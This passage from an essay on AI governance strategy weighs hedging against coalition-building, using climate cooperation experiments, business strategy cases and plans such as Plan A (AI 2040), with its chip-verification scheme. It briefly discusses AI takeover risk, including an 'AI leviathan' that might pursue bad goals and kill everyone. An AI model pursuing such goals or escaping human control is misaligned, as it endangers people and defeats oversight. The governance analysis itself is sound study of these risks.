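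Governments can also hedge against climate change. *Dikes versus Windmills* (Barrett, 2020) models countries that choose both whether to cut emissions and whether to adapt. A windmill helps every country by cutting emissions, while a dike protects only the country behind it. Barrett says the model offers no neat solution, only another perspective on the problem.

Suppose we extend the windmill game so that every country has already built dikes, which reduce the value of each windmill to 2.5 pence per country. Full cooperation would then gain £15 instead of £40. The self-enforcing treaty grows from three members to five, because it now takes five for the members to come out ahead, and they buy 50 windmills instead of 30. But each windmill is worth less, so the total gain falls from £12 to £7.50. Hedging therefore reduces what a coalition can achieve without necessarily making it smaller. If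 the dikes were so good that a windmill was worth less than 1 penny to each country, a treaty would be pointless.

### Experiments with a shared target

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how people behave in such games. They gave each member of a six-person group €40 and asked the group to raise €120. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design, in which each player could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group reached the target, everyone kept the money they had left. If it failed, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

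A fair share was €20. When the risk of loss was 10 percent, a player who gave nothing to a failing group could expect to keep €36, so it was reasonable not to try. When the risk was 90 percent, that player could expect to keep only €4, and everyone would be better off if the group reached the target. Yet only about half of the groups reached it.

Milinski's players could not discuss their plans, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let theirs propose a group target and pledge individual contributions before playing, although neither was binding. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each student lost €15.

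Some groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. For others, after they had bought their chips, a computerized wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
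| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold, because that uncertainty gave them a reason to hold back. In a group about to buy exactly 150 chips, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1. If the threshold is known to be 150, she also loses more than €15. If it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the chance of disaster rises by only 1 percentage point, which costs her 15 cents on average. She also loses the 5 cents the chip would have paid, so she is 80 cents better off, while the other nine students lose €1.80 between them.

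A player's incentives also affect how far the others can trust her pledge. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged. Cooperation was fragile even when the threshold was known, since in each of the two groups that missed it, a single student had broken a pledge.

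The coalition of ten organizations has a known threshold, because all ten have to join. AI campaigners usually don't know how much support would be enough, and governments don't know exactly how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes too dangerous. Negotiators can't remove that uncertainty about capability by agreement, but they can set a threshold for participation, for instance by writing a treaty that takes effect only once certain governments have ratified it. Each of those governments would then know that the treaty can't take effect unless it ratifies.

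Better information about a danger helps only if it is very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a 2014 follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg in which no group succeeded when the threshold was known to be between 140 and 160, but 40 percent did when it was known to be between 145 and 155.

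Hurlstone and colleagues then tested warnings that arrive partway through the game. Their 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds, and some groups learned before the sixth round that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed. The researchers compared each group's contributions with $120, the known threshold in one version and the average threshold in the others. Of the groups that knew the threshold from the start, 90 percent reached $120, compared with 30 percent of those that never received better information. The share was 40 percent with a vague warning and 70 percent with a precise one, but with ten groups in each version, even the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance.

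An AI coalition that waits for a warning sign to unite its members is taking a considerable risk, because the sign may be too vague to change what they do.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend designing treaties so that countries want to join once others have. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries outside it. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships used a technical standard for oil tankers that became more valuable to each country as others adopted it. A shared method of testing AI models might work the same way if companies that passed the test in one country could sell their models in all the others.

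### When members can protect themselves

A coalition may also fail because its members can spend their money elsewhere. In *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, Gross and De Dreu (2019) imagine a village that expects a flood. The villagers can build one dam together, or each can build a dam around their own house.

They turned this into two experiments with a total of 160 participants in groups of four. Each player received 100 points over ten rounds and would lose whatever was left unless the group put 160 points into a shared solution or the player paid for a private one. A fair share of the shared solution was 40 points, and the private solution cost between 40 and 80.

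In the first experiment, 80 percent of players solved the problem together when the private solution cost twice as much as a fair share of the shared one. When the two cost the same, so that cooperation would have saved nothing, 99 percent solved it alone. Groups generally cooperated only when the private solution cost at least 1.7 times a fair share. When it cost more than a fair share but less than 1.7 times as much, groups often wasted points because some players paid for the shared solution while others protected themselves. Across all prices, the average group could have saved 45 points by coordinating.

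In the second experiment, players could also pay to reduce each other's earnings. Punishment made groups more likely to choose the shared solution, but it left them poorer overall. Players who gave more than their fair share mainly punished those who protected themselves, and those players punished them back. Free riding didn't fall. The leaders of a campaign for an AI treaty might likewise be unwise to attack organizations that prepare for its failure.

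Gross and De Dreu couldn't determine why people chose private solutions. Players may have feared that others would exploit them, doubted that the group would succeed, or simply preferred to rely on themselves. The reason matters because a coalition can reassure members who doubt its chances by publishing who has signed, but that won't win over a government that values independence for its own sake.

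Unequal access to private solutions adds another problem. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, ran a similar game with 50 groups of four. Without a private option, 78 percent of groups solved the problem together. In half of the groups, two players had 120 units each and two had 60, and the shared solution cost 180, so the poorer players couldn't afford it without help. When private solutions were available, the richer players often contributed nothing, and the poorer players spent most of their money on the shared solution and were the most likely to lose everything.

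At some prices, only the richer players could afford to protect themselves, and when they withdrew their support, the poorer players contributed more. Gross and colleagues suggest that the richer players were partly using the private option to pressure the others. A country with strong cyber defenses and its own advanced AI models could similarly demand that weaker countries carry more of the burden of an AI treaty.

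Unlike a private dam, a safety organization's hedge usually benefits other people too, as when the organization trains emergency planners or drafts a law for a world without a treaty. These experiments therefore apply more to governments and companies that protect themselves than to nonprofits that prepare for everyone.

Costly hedges can also encourage cooperation by giving people a reason to prevent the damage. Doncaster, Tavoni and Dyke (2017), in *Using adaptation insurance to incentivize climate-change mitigation*, model a country in which every household must buy insurance against climate disasters. Households can also contribute to a fund for cutting emissions. Everyone's premium falls as the fund grows, and reaches zero when the fund meets its target.

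They calculate that the fund can reach its target if the full premium is at least four times the target per household. Their British target is £1.3 billion a year, or about £49 per household, so the premium would have to be at least about £197. At that minimum, half of the households in the model contribute about £98 each and the other half contribute nothing.

This result is mathematical, and nobody had tried the scheme at the time of publication. It also assumes that everyone contributes at first. If nobody does, the fund stays empty and cooperation never starts. Politics could also be an obstacle. The British government dropped the real £1.3 billion target within a year after the public objected to paying about £50 per household.

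Doncaster and colleagues acknowledge that insurance can undermine cooperation when it is voluntary. Their scheme avoids this by making the insurance compulsory and tying its price to progress on the shared goal. An ordinary hedge, whose price does not depend on what the group does, would not protect cooperation in this way. An AI version might require developers to insure against accidents and lower everyone's premiums as the industry paid into a common fund for safety research.

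### What student games leave out

These experiments isolate causes well. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only what players knew about the threshold and the loss, so they can be confident that uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse in their game. Their results don't show how often governments would fail to cooperate under the same conditions.

Players in most of these games gained nothing when someone else lost, but an AI company may gain customers when a rival delays a model, and a government may gain military power when another holds back. A country might therefore refuse a treaty that would make everyone safer if it expected to win the race. Players also saw exactly what the others had contributed, while AI developers can hide much of their work, so the games didn't test verification. Both differences suggest that cooperation on AI will be harder than in the laboratory.

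Other differences point the other way. Governments deal with each other for decades, write binding treaties and punish each other through trade. They can also talk for months, while most of these players could only submit numbers. Two governments and a few companies control most of the leading AI systems, so a useful coalition might need fewer members than the students' groups had.

Unlike the players in these games, government negotiators also answer to ministers, voters and industries that may want different things. The players in most of these games started out equal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which, for the first three rounds, the software made three players contribute the maximum and the other three contribute nothing. The unequal pattern continued after the players were free to choose, unless they could announce their plans to each other.

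Milinski has heard these objections but is convinced, according to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences*, that his game captures the basic interaction at climate talks, although the real situation is far more complex. That is a reasonable defense of using the games to find out what helps or harms cooperation, but it doesn't justify applying their percentages to a treaty between the United States and China.

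### Shaping a market

Companies face a coordination problem when they want an industry to adopt their technology. Hugh Courtney's *Making the most of uncertainty* (2001) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a company should try to shape its market when important factors are highly uncertain and it can influence them, and adapt when they are fairly stable or beyond its control. Adapting includes hedging, following a leader quickly, running many experiments and keeping the organization flexible.

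The electronics retailer Circuit City misjudged its influence when it backed Divx, a rival to the DVD format. It needed other retailers to promote Divx, but they were reluctant because each player they sold meant paying royalties to Circuit City, a competitor. An AI company that promotes a safety standard built around its own products could meet the same resistance.

Minnetonka, which launched the liquid soap Softsoap, didn't need allies. Only two companies made the plastic pumps for the bottles, and Minnetonka ordered their entire output, 100 million pumps. That kept larger competitors from fully entering the market for 18 to 24 months. Hewlett-Packard couldn't control how many printers people in each country would buy, so it adapted by waiting for firm orders before customizing the printers. This saved about $3 million a month.

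Courtney's rule is less complete than the single-actor rule because it leaves out how bad the default future would be and what else the money could achieve. But he adds that in the most uncertain markets, shaping may bring higher returns at lower risk, because other companies are looking for someone to follow. If a credible company commits to a standard, others may join because they expect everyone else to. In the example of the ten organizations, such a leader could raise each member's confidence in the others above 73 percent. Courtney's main example is Netscape and its early web browser, but one success can't show how often such leaders find followers.

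He also cites research by his employer, McKinsey, which found that 86 percent of the biggest business winners from 1985 to 1995 had mainly followed shaping strategies. The researchers studied the 50 "stars" with the greatest growth in sales, profit and market value, so about 43 were shapers. But they looked only at winners, so the finding doesn't show whether shaping improved a company's chances. If 4,300 companies had tried to shape their markets and 350 had adapted, 1 percent of the shapers and 2 percent of the adapters would have become stars.

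The real numbers may well have been more favorable to shaping. Rindova and Courtney (2020), in *To Shape or Adapt*, think that most companies probably adapt by default. If so, shapers were overrepresented among the stars. They may also have been overrepresented among the bankruptcies, because large bets produce both big winners and big losers. It is also easy to decide, after a company has won, that it shaped its market. And McKinsey sells advice on strategy, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that bold strategies succeed. The figure is weak evidence even for business, and almost no evidence about a safety organization's chances.

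Rindova and Courtney explain that shapers persuade others by making large commitments to change what everyone else expects. Tesla took deposits for its Model 3 before it could deliver the car, and 375,000 orders in the first month showed other companies that many people wanted electric cars. Tesla also opened its patents to competitors. Ford adapted instead, running small experiments and keeping several engine technologies available.

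They suggest that persuasion may matter more to a shaper than size, which would be good news for small safety organizations. One of their examples is Rent the Runway, a small start-up that overcame designers' resistance to renting out dresses by buying expensive inventory. But they offer this as an idea for future research, supported by anecdotes. Even Tesla depended on money and expertise from larger partners such as Toyota and Daimler. Adapting takes persuasion too, since Ford's chief executive lost his job after three years. A safety organization that hedges may have to convince its donors that preparing for several futures isn't indecision.

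### When hedging weakens the leader

A coalition leader that hedges in public may weaken its case to potential partners. Courtney's example is Qualcomm, which wanted phone companies to adopt its CDMA technology as the standard for the next generation of mobile phones. Qualcomm could have protected itself by also making chips for a competing technology. But Courtney argues that potential partners would then have doubted its claim that CDMA was better, so Qualcomm had to be fully committed, or at least appear to be, to win the contest.

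The harm from such doubts can easily exceed the value of the hedge. Suppose one of the ten organizations leads the campaign, and the coalition has a 70 percent chance of holding together, which makes the overall chance of reaching the target 38 percent. The leader uses spare money to buy a hedge that adds 2 units to the value of the default future, without cutting its contribution to the campaign. Because the default future is 62 percent likely, the hedge has an expected gain of 1.24 units. If the other members notice and the coalition's chance of holding together falls from 70 to 66 percent, the whole gain disappears.

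Followers have more freedom to hedge than leaders do. In the late 1980s, software companies wrote programs for several competing operating systems because they didn't know which would win. None of those systems depended on one software company's commitment the way CDMA depended on Qualcomm's. A minor member of an AI coalition can probably prepare for the coalition's failure without alarming anyone, but the government that proposed the treaty has to be more careful.

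Some hedges send a worse signal than others. If Qualcomm had made rival chips, it would have helped the rival standard win. A treaty campaigner who trains emergency planners doesn't make the treaty's failure more likely in the same way, and many of the planners' skills would be useful even with a treaty. A government that builds more powerful AI systems in case talks fail is much more like a Qualcomm that made rival chips, because it is investing in the race that the treaty is meant to prevent.

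A visible hedge may even help if it shows that the leader can survive a failure and doesn't have to accept a bad deal. Courtney doesn't test either effect. He only argues about how Qualcomm's partners would have reacted to something the company didn't do. A leader who is unsure could ask its allies how they would react to a hedge before making it, or leave the hedging to an organization outside the coalition.

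Rindova and Courtney point out that a company can take different approaches to different uncertainties, for example by adapting to changes in technology while trying to shape regulation. A government could do the same by publicly committing to one treaty while funding several ways to verify it. Its allies would have little reason to interpret the funding as doubt about the treaty.

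## Written plans and scenarios for a target future

An organization has to describe what a campaign is for before it can ask others to join. Several groups have described target futures for AI in detail. Such a plan is weak evidence that its target will come about, because the author chose the outcome, but it is much better evidence of what the target would require.

### Choosing an end state

In 2024 Convergence Analysis argued that people working on AI governance should decide what future they want and plan backwards from it. It expected this to be easier than guarding against each danger separately, much as chess beginners learn one sound arrangement of pieces instead of memorizing every opening trap.

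An end state has to be very safe because small risks add up. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a century. Convergence Analysis therefore looks for end states that should last hundreds or thousands of years on average. They must also leave people free to change course, which rules out a safe but permanent dictatorship. The strategy for reaching an end state has to be plausible, so it can't rely on every leading company agreeing to stop at once. It also has to include actions that someone can take, so waiting for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify.

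Convergence Analysis examines three end states. Under a moratorium, governments would indefinitely prevent anyone from developing AI beyond a certain level, which would require worldwide control over computing power. An "AI leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Defensive acceleration would keep protective technologies, such as those for cybersecurity and biosecurity, permanently ahead of offensive ones.

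Each of these plans could fail for different reasons. Governments have strong military and economic reasons to reject a moratorium. The builders of a leviathan would first have to learn how to control it, and any mistake in its design might be permanent. Defensive acceleration needs governments to fund work that companies have little reason to do, and people can't always tell in advance whether a technology will favor attack or defense.

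Convergence Analysis doesn't choose among the three, but it considers the leviathan not worth building if the chance that the leviathan would pursue bad goals is greater than the chance that a moratorium would succeed without it. This rule compares one option's chance of failure with the other's chance of success, when it should compare their chances of success. If the leviathan had a 40 percent chance of pursuing bad goals and the moratorium had a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the rule would reject a leviathan with a 60 percent chance of working in favor of a moratorium half as likely to work. A better rule would also consider how bad each failure would be. A failed moratorium would return the world to the default future, where hedges may still help, whereas a hostile leviathan might kill everyone.

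In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare a larger set of plans. They describe nine "strategic visions" of how the world could get safely through the arrival of powerful AI. According to BlueDot's course readings page *Visions of Victory*, the visions differ in whether governments or companies are in control and in whether one project or many develop the technology. Delaney and colleagues rate each vision for feasibility and for the risks of an AI takeover, a war and a concentration of power, but they call these ratings subjective.

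They find that some policy objectives, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, are desirable in almost all of the visions. The value of others depends on the vision. A larger American lead over China, for example, is less valuable to someone who wants to preserve a balance of power. Comparing visions this way is useful for finding robust strategies, but all nine describe success, and the world may well achieve none of them. A hedge has to be useful in that case too. Better cybersecurity probably would be, since a stolen model is dangerous whether or not anyone has a plan.

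The best vision also depends on facts that nobody knows yet. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a 2024 paper by Martin and colleagues, compares three strategies under different assumptions about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it is to align, meaning to get it to pursue the goals people intend. International cooperation on development works best if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking a national advantage becomes more viable if time is short or alignment is moderately hard, especially if other countries seem unlikely to cooperate. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, although a short timeline would also leave governments little time to arrange one. Martin and colleagues consider a moratorium the least viable of the three strategies.

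Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that working backwards from a goal can be useful, but thinks it is a mistake to fixate on one outcome chosen in advance. She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, a world of experiment and competition, and stasis, in which someone controls events with detailed rules. She sees a good deal of stasis in AI safety proposals. The vast majority of the theories of victory she has heard involve a single project building advanced AI, and their supporters usually put off the question of what happens next. She does not consider a plan successful if it prevents disaster by massively concentrating power.

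Toner's objection applies most directly to the leviathan. Convergence Analysis partly anticipates it by requiring an end state to leave people's options open, but people could still lose those options on the way there. Toner admits she has no complete alternative, and that dynamism is no help if everyone is dead. She favors measures such as transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits, which would help people respond to whatever happens. These are also among the measures that *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on.

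### Plan A and its conditions

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, better known by its subtitle, Plan A. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, though the group finds it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, until 2040. Without the agreement, companies would have built it by 2030. The governments let AI reach the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and then pause while researchers work on making more powerful systems safe.

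Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the alternatives that Plan A sketches. The United States could sabotage foreign projects to gain time (Plan B), use its lead to work on safety (Plan C), race to superintelligence (Plan D) or join in shutting down advanced AI (Plan S). Plan A treats Plan D as the default future.

Plan A requires American leaders who want it. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner adopts the plan. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that, by convention, the Americans in the story make only good choices, while everyone else acts in their own interests and tries to cheat when it benefits them.

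Critics complain that the scenario assumes the political will that a real plan would have to create. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI and China as a single issue. The reader also thought a government alarmed about AI might simply take over the companies, a possibility missing from the scenario.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doesn't dispute the assumption. In an August 2026 Lawfare interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, he describes the scenario as a way to give policy advice, so it follows a government that takes the advice. He has also defended recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. This is a reasonable defense of the plan as a description of what a treaty would need, but an organization deciding whether to campaign for Plan A also needs to know how likely a government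 is to adopt it.

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt such a plan. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments do so and avoid total catastrophe.

Mowshowitz replies to skeptics that political limits can move quickly. In January 2020, hardly anyone expected the US government to respond to Covid with trillions of dollars in payments. The possibility of such sudden shifts is a reason to keep plans ready for a crisis. But governments may not pick this plan, since a crisis could equally lead to a takeover of the companies or a faster race.

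China also has to agree. Alexander relays two reasons it might: Chinese leaders share some of the same worries about AI, and China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But a tie would also require the United States to give up its lead. Some critics whom Mowshowitz quotes think that China would accept equality but not permanent second place, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If so, there may be no terms that both would accept. Mowshowitz agrees that finding such terms would be difficult, but points out that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them.

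In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in World War II. Their officials coordinated constantly even while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. But both countries were already at war with Germany, so neither government had to be persuaded that the threat was real. The dialogue that the United States and China set up in September 2026 is far looser than either the wartime alliance or Plan A.

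In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the United States and China reach a deal, a choice Kokotajlo told Lawfare he may regret. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, who largely build on American progress. This order would make the plan less fragile, since domestic rules could do some good even if China refused.

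### Finding the chips

If both governments agree, they have to be able to catch each other cheating. Under Plan A, they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centers that both sides can inspect. Controlling new chips is easier, because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace others through sales records. Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten.

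The monitoring devices would take one or two years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate for a secure processor was similar, although they expected most other methods to take longer. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. If these figures are right, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The missing 1.5 percent limits how long the deal can safely last. The authors assume the worst case, in which China hides that share of its chips and uses them to train military AI in secret. Its declared chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1, and they calculate that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The governments therefore have to get what they want from the deal before then.

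This deadline is sensitive to the estimate. If inspectors found only 95 percent of the chips, a secret project could have more than three times as many. If its speed increased in proportion, a ten-year job would take three years. Researchers need time as well as chips, so the effect would probably be smaller, but an error of a few percentage points in the tracing could still shorten the deal by years.

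The history of old treaties is another reason not to rely on the deal for too long. Alexander notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. If the AI deal had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so someone might eventually be able to train a dangerous system on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

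A deal that collapsed could leave the world worse off than no deal. Kokotajlo expects that by then countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, which would make a renewed race correspondingly faster. In the earlier decision model, a failed attempt at shaping would lower the value of the default future.

The plan therefore includes a hedge. Each country would be able to destroy the data centers that the other had built since the deal began, either with remote switches or by attacking them in a third country. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's territory. But this hedge depends on the host countries agreeing to it. One of the critics Mowshowitz quotes can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if China chose Canada because it would be an easy target.

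The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies another gap, arguing that the plan is only half a deal because it covers inspection and deterrence in detail but includes almost nothing on how the two governments would make decisions. For example, they would have to decide how quickly to raise the shared limit on AI capabilities and what to do when their experts disagreed.

### Testing a policy with a story

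The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story partly to test the plan. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the method. Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting on their incentives. If the writer can't produce such a scenario, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

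The method changed Plan A. In an early version, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Its authors then realized that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story and gave verification a higher priority in their own policy work.

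Other plans may stop too soon. Many people want the United States to beat China to human-level AI, but the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do next. If China were a year behind, the United States could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China its technology or enjoy a year of faster growth. Anyone writing the scenario has to choose, and each choice provokes a Chinese response.

A scenario can also show that a policy doesn't address the main problem. Suppose an American company isn't sure it can control its newest system, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI Futures Project argues that a law making developers liable for harm would do little to change what the company decides. A supporter of the law could reply that it is meant for other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI. The two sides would then know that they disagree about which future is likely.

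Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint in a bid for a construction contract. A client should insist on seeing a blueprint, but having one isn't enough reason to hire a builder. For a small policy, the project suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how much the writer had to change the expected future to make it matter.

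Scenarios can also mislead the people who write them. People tend to judge an event as more likely once they have imagined it in detail, and the AI Futures Project considers attachment to a single scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) warns that popular stories about AI could bring hidden assumptions into policymaking and leave less room for other approaches.

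Scenario scrutiny can improve a plan for reaching the target future, but it can't replace scenario planning, which *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. An organization needs scenario planning to find out how the same plan would perform if the target were out of reach.

Plan A does not fully pass its own test, because the American government's good choices are assumed and don't follow from its incentives. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post on the method argued that a scenario is fiction if nobody in it has the authority to pause, verify or enforce anything. Replying to another reader, the post's author said that a plan loses credit if it works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, but that the planner can still defend it by giving reasons to expect that behavior.

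By that standard, Plan A still needs to explain why a president would choose it over a race. Richard Ngo, a researcher who criticized drafts of the plan, found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. The supplement fixes the labeling, but the plan still assumes that a president would choose it.

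### One path or several

Marius Hobbhahn, another early reader, first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that the plan was still the best available. Both reactions are reasonable, because a plan can be better than every alternative and still be likely to fail.

The probabilities of a plan's conditions multiply, like those of the convenient assumptions discussed earlier. If a plan has eight independent conditions and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all eight hold is only 43 percent. At 80 percent each, the chance is 17 percent.

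The calculation is too pessimistic if the same event would help with several conditions. Suppose a crisis has a 50 percent chance of happening, and each of the eight conditions is 99 percent likely with the crisis and 81 percent likely without it. Each condition is still 90 percent likely on average, but the chance that all eight hold rises from 43 to 55 percent. A frightening AI accident might have this effect on Plan A by making both governments more willing to negotiate and accept inspectors.

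A planner can also add a backup path, but to be useful it has to work when the main plan's weakest condition fails. Suppose the backup has four independent conditions that are each 80 percent likely, which gives it a 41 percent chance of working. If it shares no conditions with the main plan, the chance that at least one path works is 66 percent. But if both paths depend on a US government willing to act, and that is only 20 percent likely, the overall chance can't exceed 20 percent however many such paths the planner adds.

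Some plans can also succeed in part. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, argues that a weaker version would still be valuable, because verification and openness about research would achieve a lot by themselves and could lead to a better deal later. If he is right, the plan can keep some value even if one condition fails, so multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions understates the plan's value.

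*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four trajectories for AI and lists about 400 research questions that could help people deal with them. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which had recently shifted its focus from technical research toward policy and communications.

In the Off Switch and Halt trajectory, countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI development worldwide and eventually use it. In the US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development everywhere. Under Light-Touch, companies carry on with little regulation, much as they did in 2025. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to disrupt any project they consider dangerous. The table gives the paper's own ratings of the risks.

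| Trajectory | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Off Switch and Halt looks best, but these ratings assume that each trajectory has already come about. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing a halt separately, as one of its drawbacks. An organization that chose the safest row would be ignoring how likely it was to reach each future. The ratings are also judgments by people who already thought a halt was the most credible way to avoid extinction.

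For now, they are asking for less than a halt. They want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, which they call an off switch, and to decide later whether to use it. The off switch is an option in the sense used earlier. Governments that disagree about the danger could still support building it, since the monitoring involved would also help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous technology. Plan A would require more of governments, because they would have to accept limits on AI as soon as the deal began.

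The off switch only postpones the need for political will, because governments would still have to agree to use it, possibly while AI was bringing them large economic and military gains. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that someone could abuse such a system for authoritarian purposes, though they think careful design and shared control would reduce the risk.

They also look for ways to move from one trajectory to another. A US National Project could turn into a halt if the government concluded that continuing was too dangerous. Countries that threatened each other with sabotage would need to watch each other's projects closely, and that could develop into formal monitoring. Some research, such as measuring what different countries' AI systems can do, would be useful on more than one trajectory.

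Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI down entirely. He can therefore support the same first steps as the AI Futures Project while expecting a different outcome.

Others disagree about whether there is a problem that needs such a plan. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, isn't sure whether superintelligence is coming soon, so he favors defensive work that would be worthwhile either way, including more secure software and better protection against pandemics.

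Buterin also suggests a conditional commitment. People who disagree about AI would choose warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and agree to take a slowdown more seriously if enough of them appeared by a certain date. Both sides could accept because each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that such an agreement would hold, since developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation. The signs might also appear too late to be useful, especially if secret research were far ahead of what the public could see.

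### From requirements to influence

A detailed plan can help an organization decide where to seek influence. Suppose Plan A has a 30 percent chance of winning over American leaders. If it does, China has a 50 percent chance of agreeing. The chips then have an 80 percent chance of being traceable and verifiable, and the deal has an 80 percent chance of lasting long enough. These invented figures give the plan a 9.6 percent chance overall, which is within the authors' range.

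Raising the chance of successful verification from 80 to 90 percent would add 1.2 percentage points to the total, while raising the chance of winning over American leaders from 30 to 40 percent would add 3.2 points. The same improvement adds more when applied to the least likely condition. But engineers might achieve the first improvement with a few good laboratories, while campaigners might spend ten times as much on the second and change nothing. A scenario does not help with that comparison, because its author decides how everyone responds.

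A scenario's popularity doesn't settle the question either. According to 80,000 Hours, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. After *AI 2040* came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking that the government have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic responded favorably. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found this very encouraging, but the fact that the petition followed his group's plan doesn't show that the plan caused it.

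The authors' estimate of 5 to 20 percent also doesn't show how much their work changed the chance. If the true chance is 10 percent, it might have been 2 percent without their work, or still 10 percent.

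## The record of campaigns, bills and laws

Campaigns that have ended provide better evidence about influence. Since 2023, outside organizations have asked AI companies to pause, sponsored state bills and fought attempts in Congress to override state laws. Some of these organizations got the result they wanted, but that doesn't show that they caused it.

### Credit and the chance of being decisive

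Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that counterfactual influence gives odd results when several groups work on the same thing. Suppose three groups back a law, and any two would have been enough to pass it. If one had not backed it, the law would still have passed, so each group has zero counterfactual influence, even though the law would have failed if none of them had backed it.

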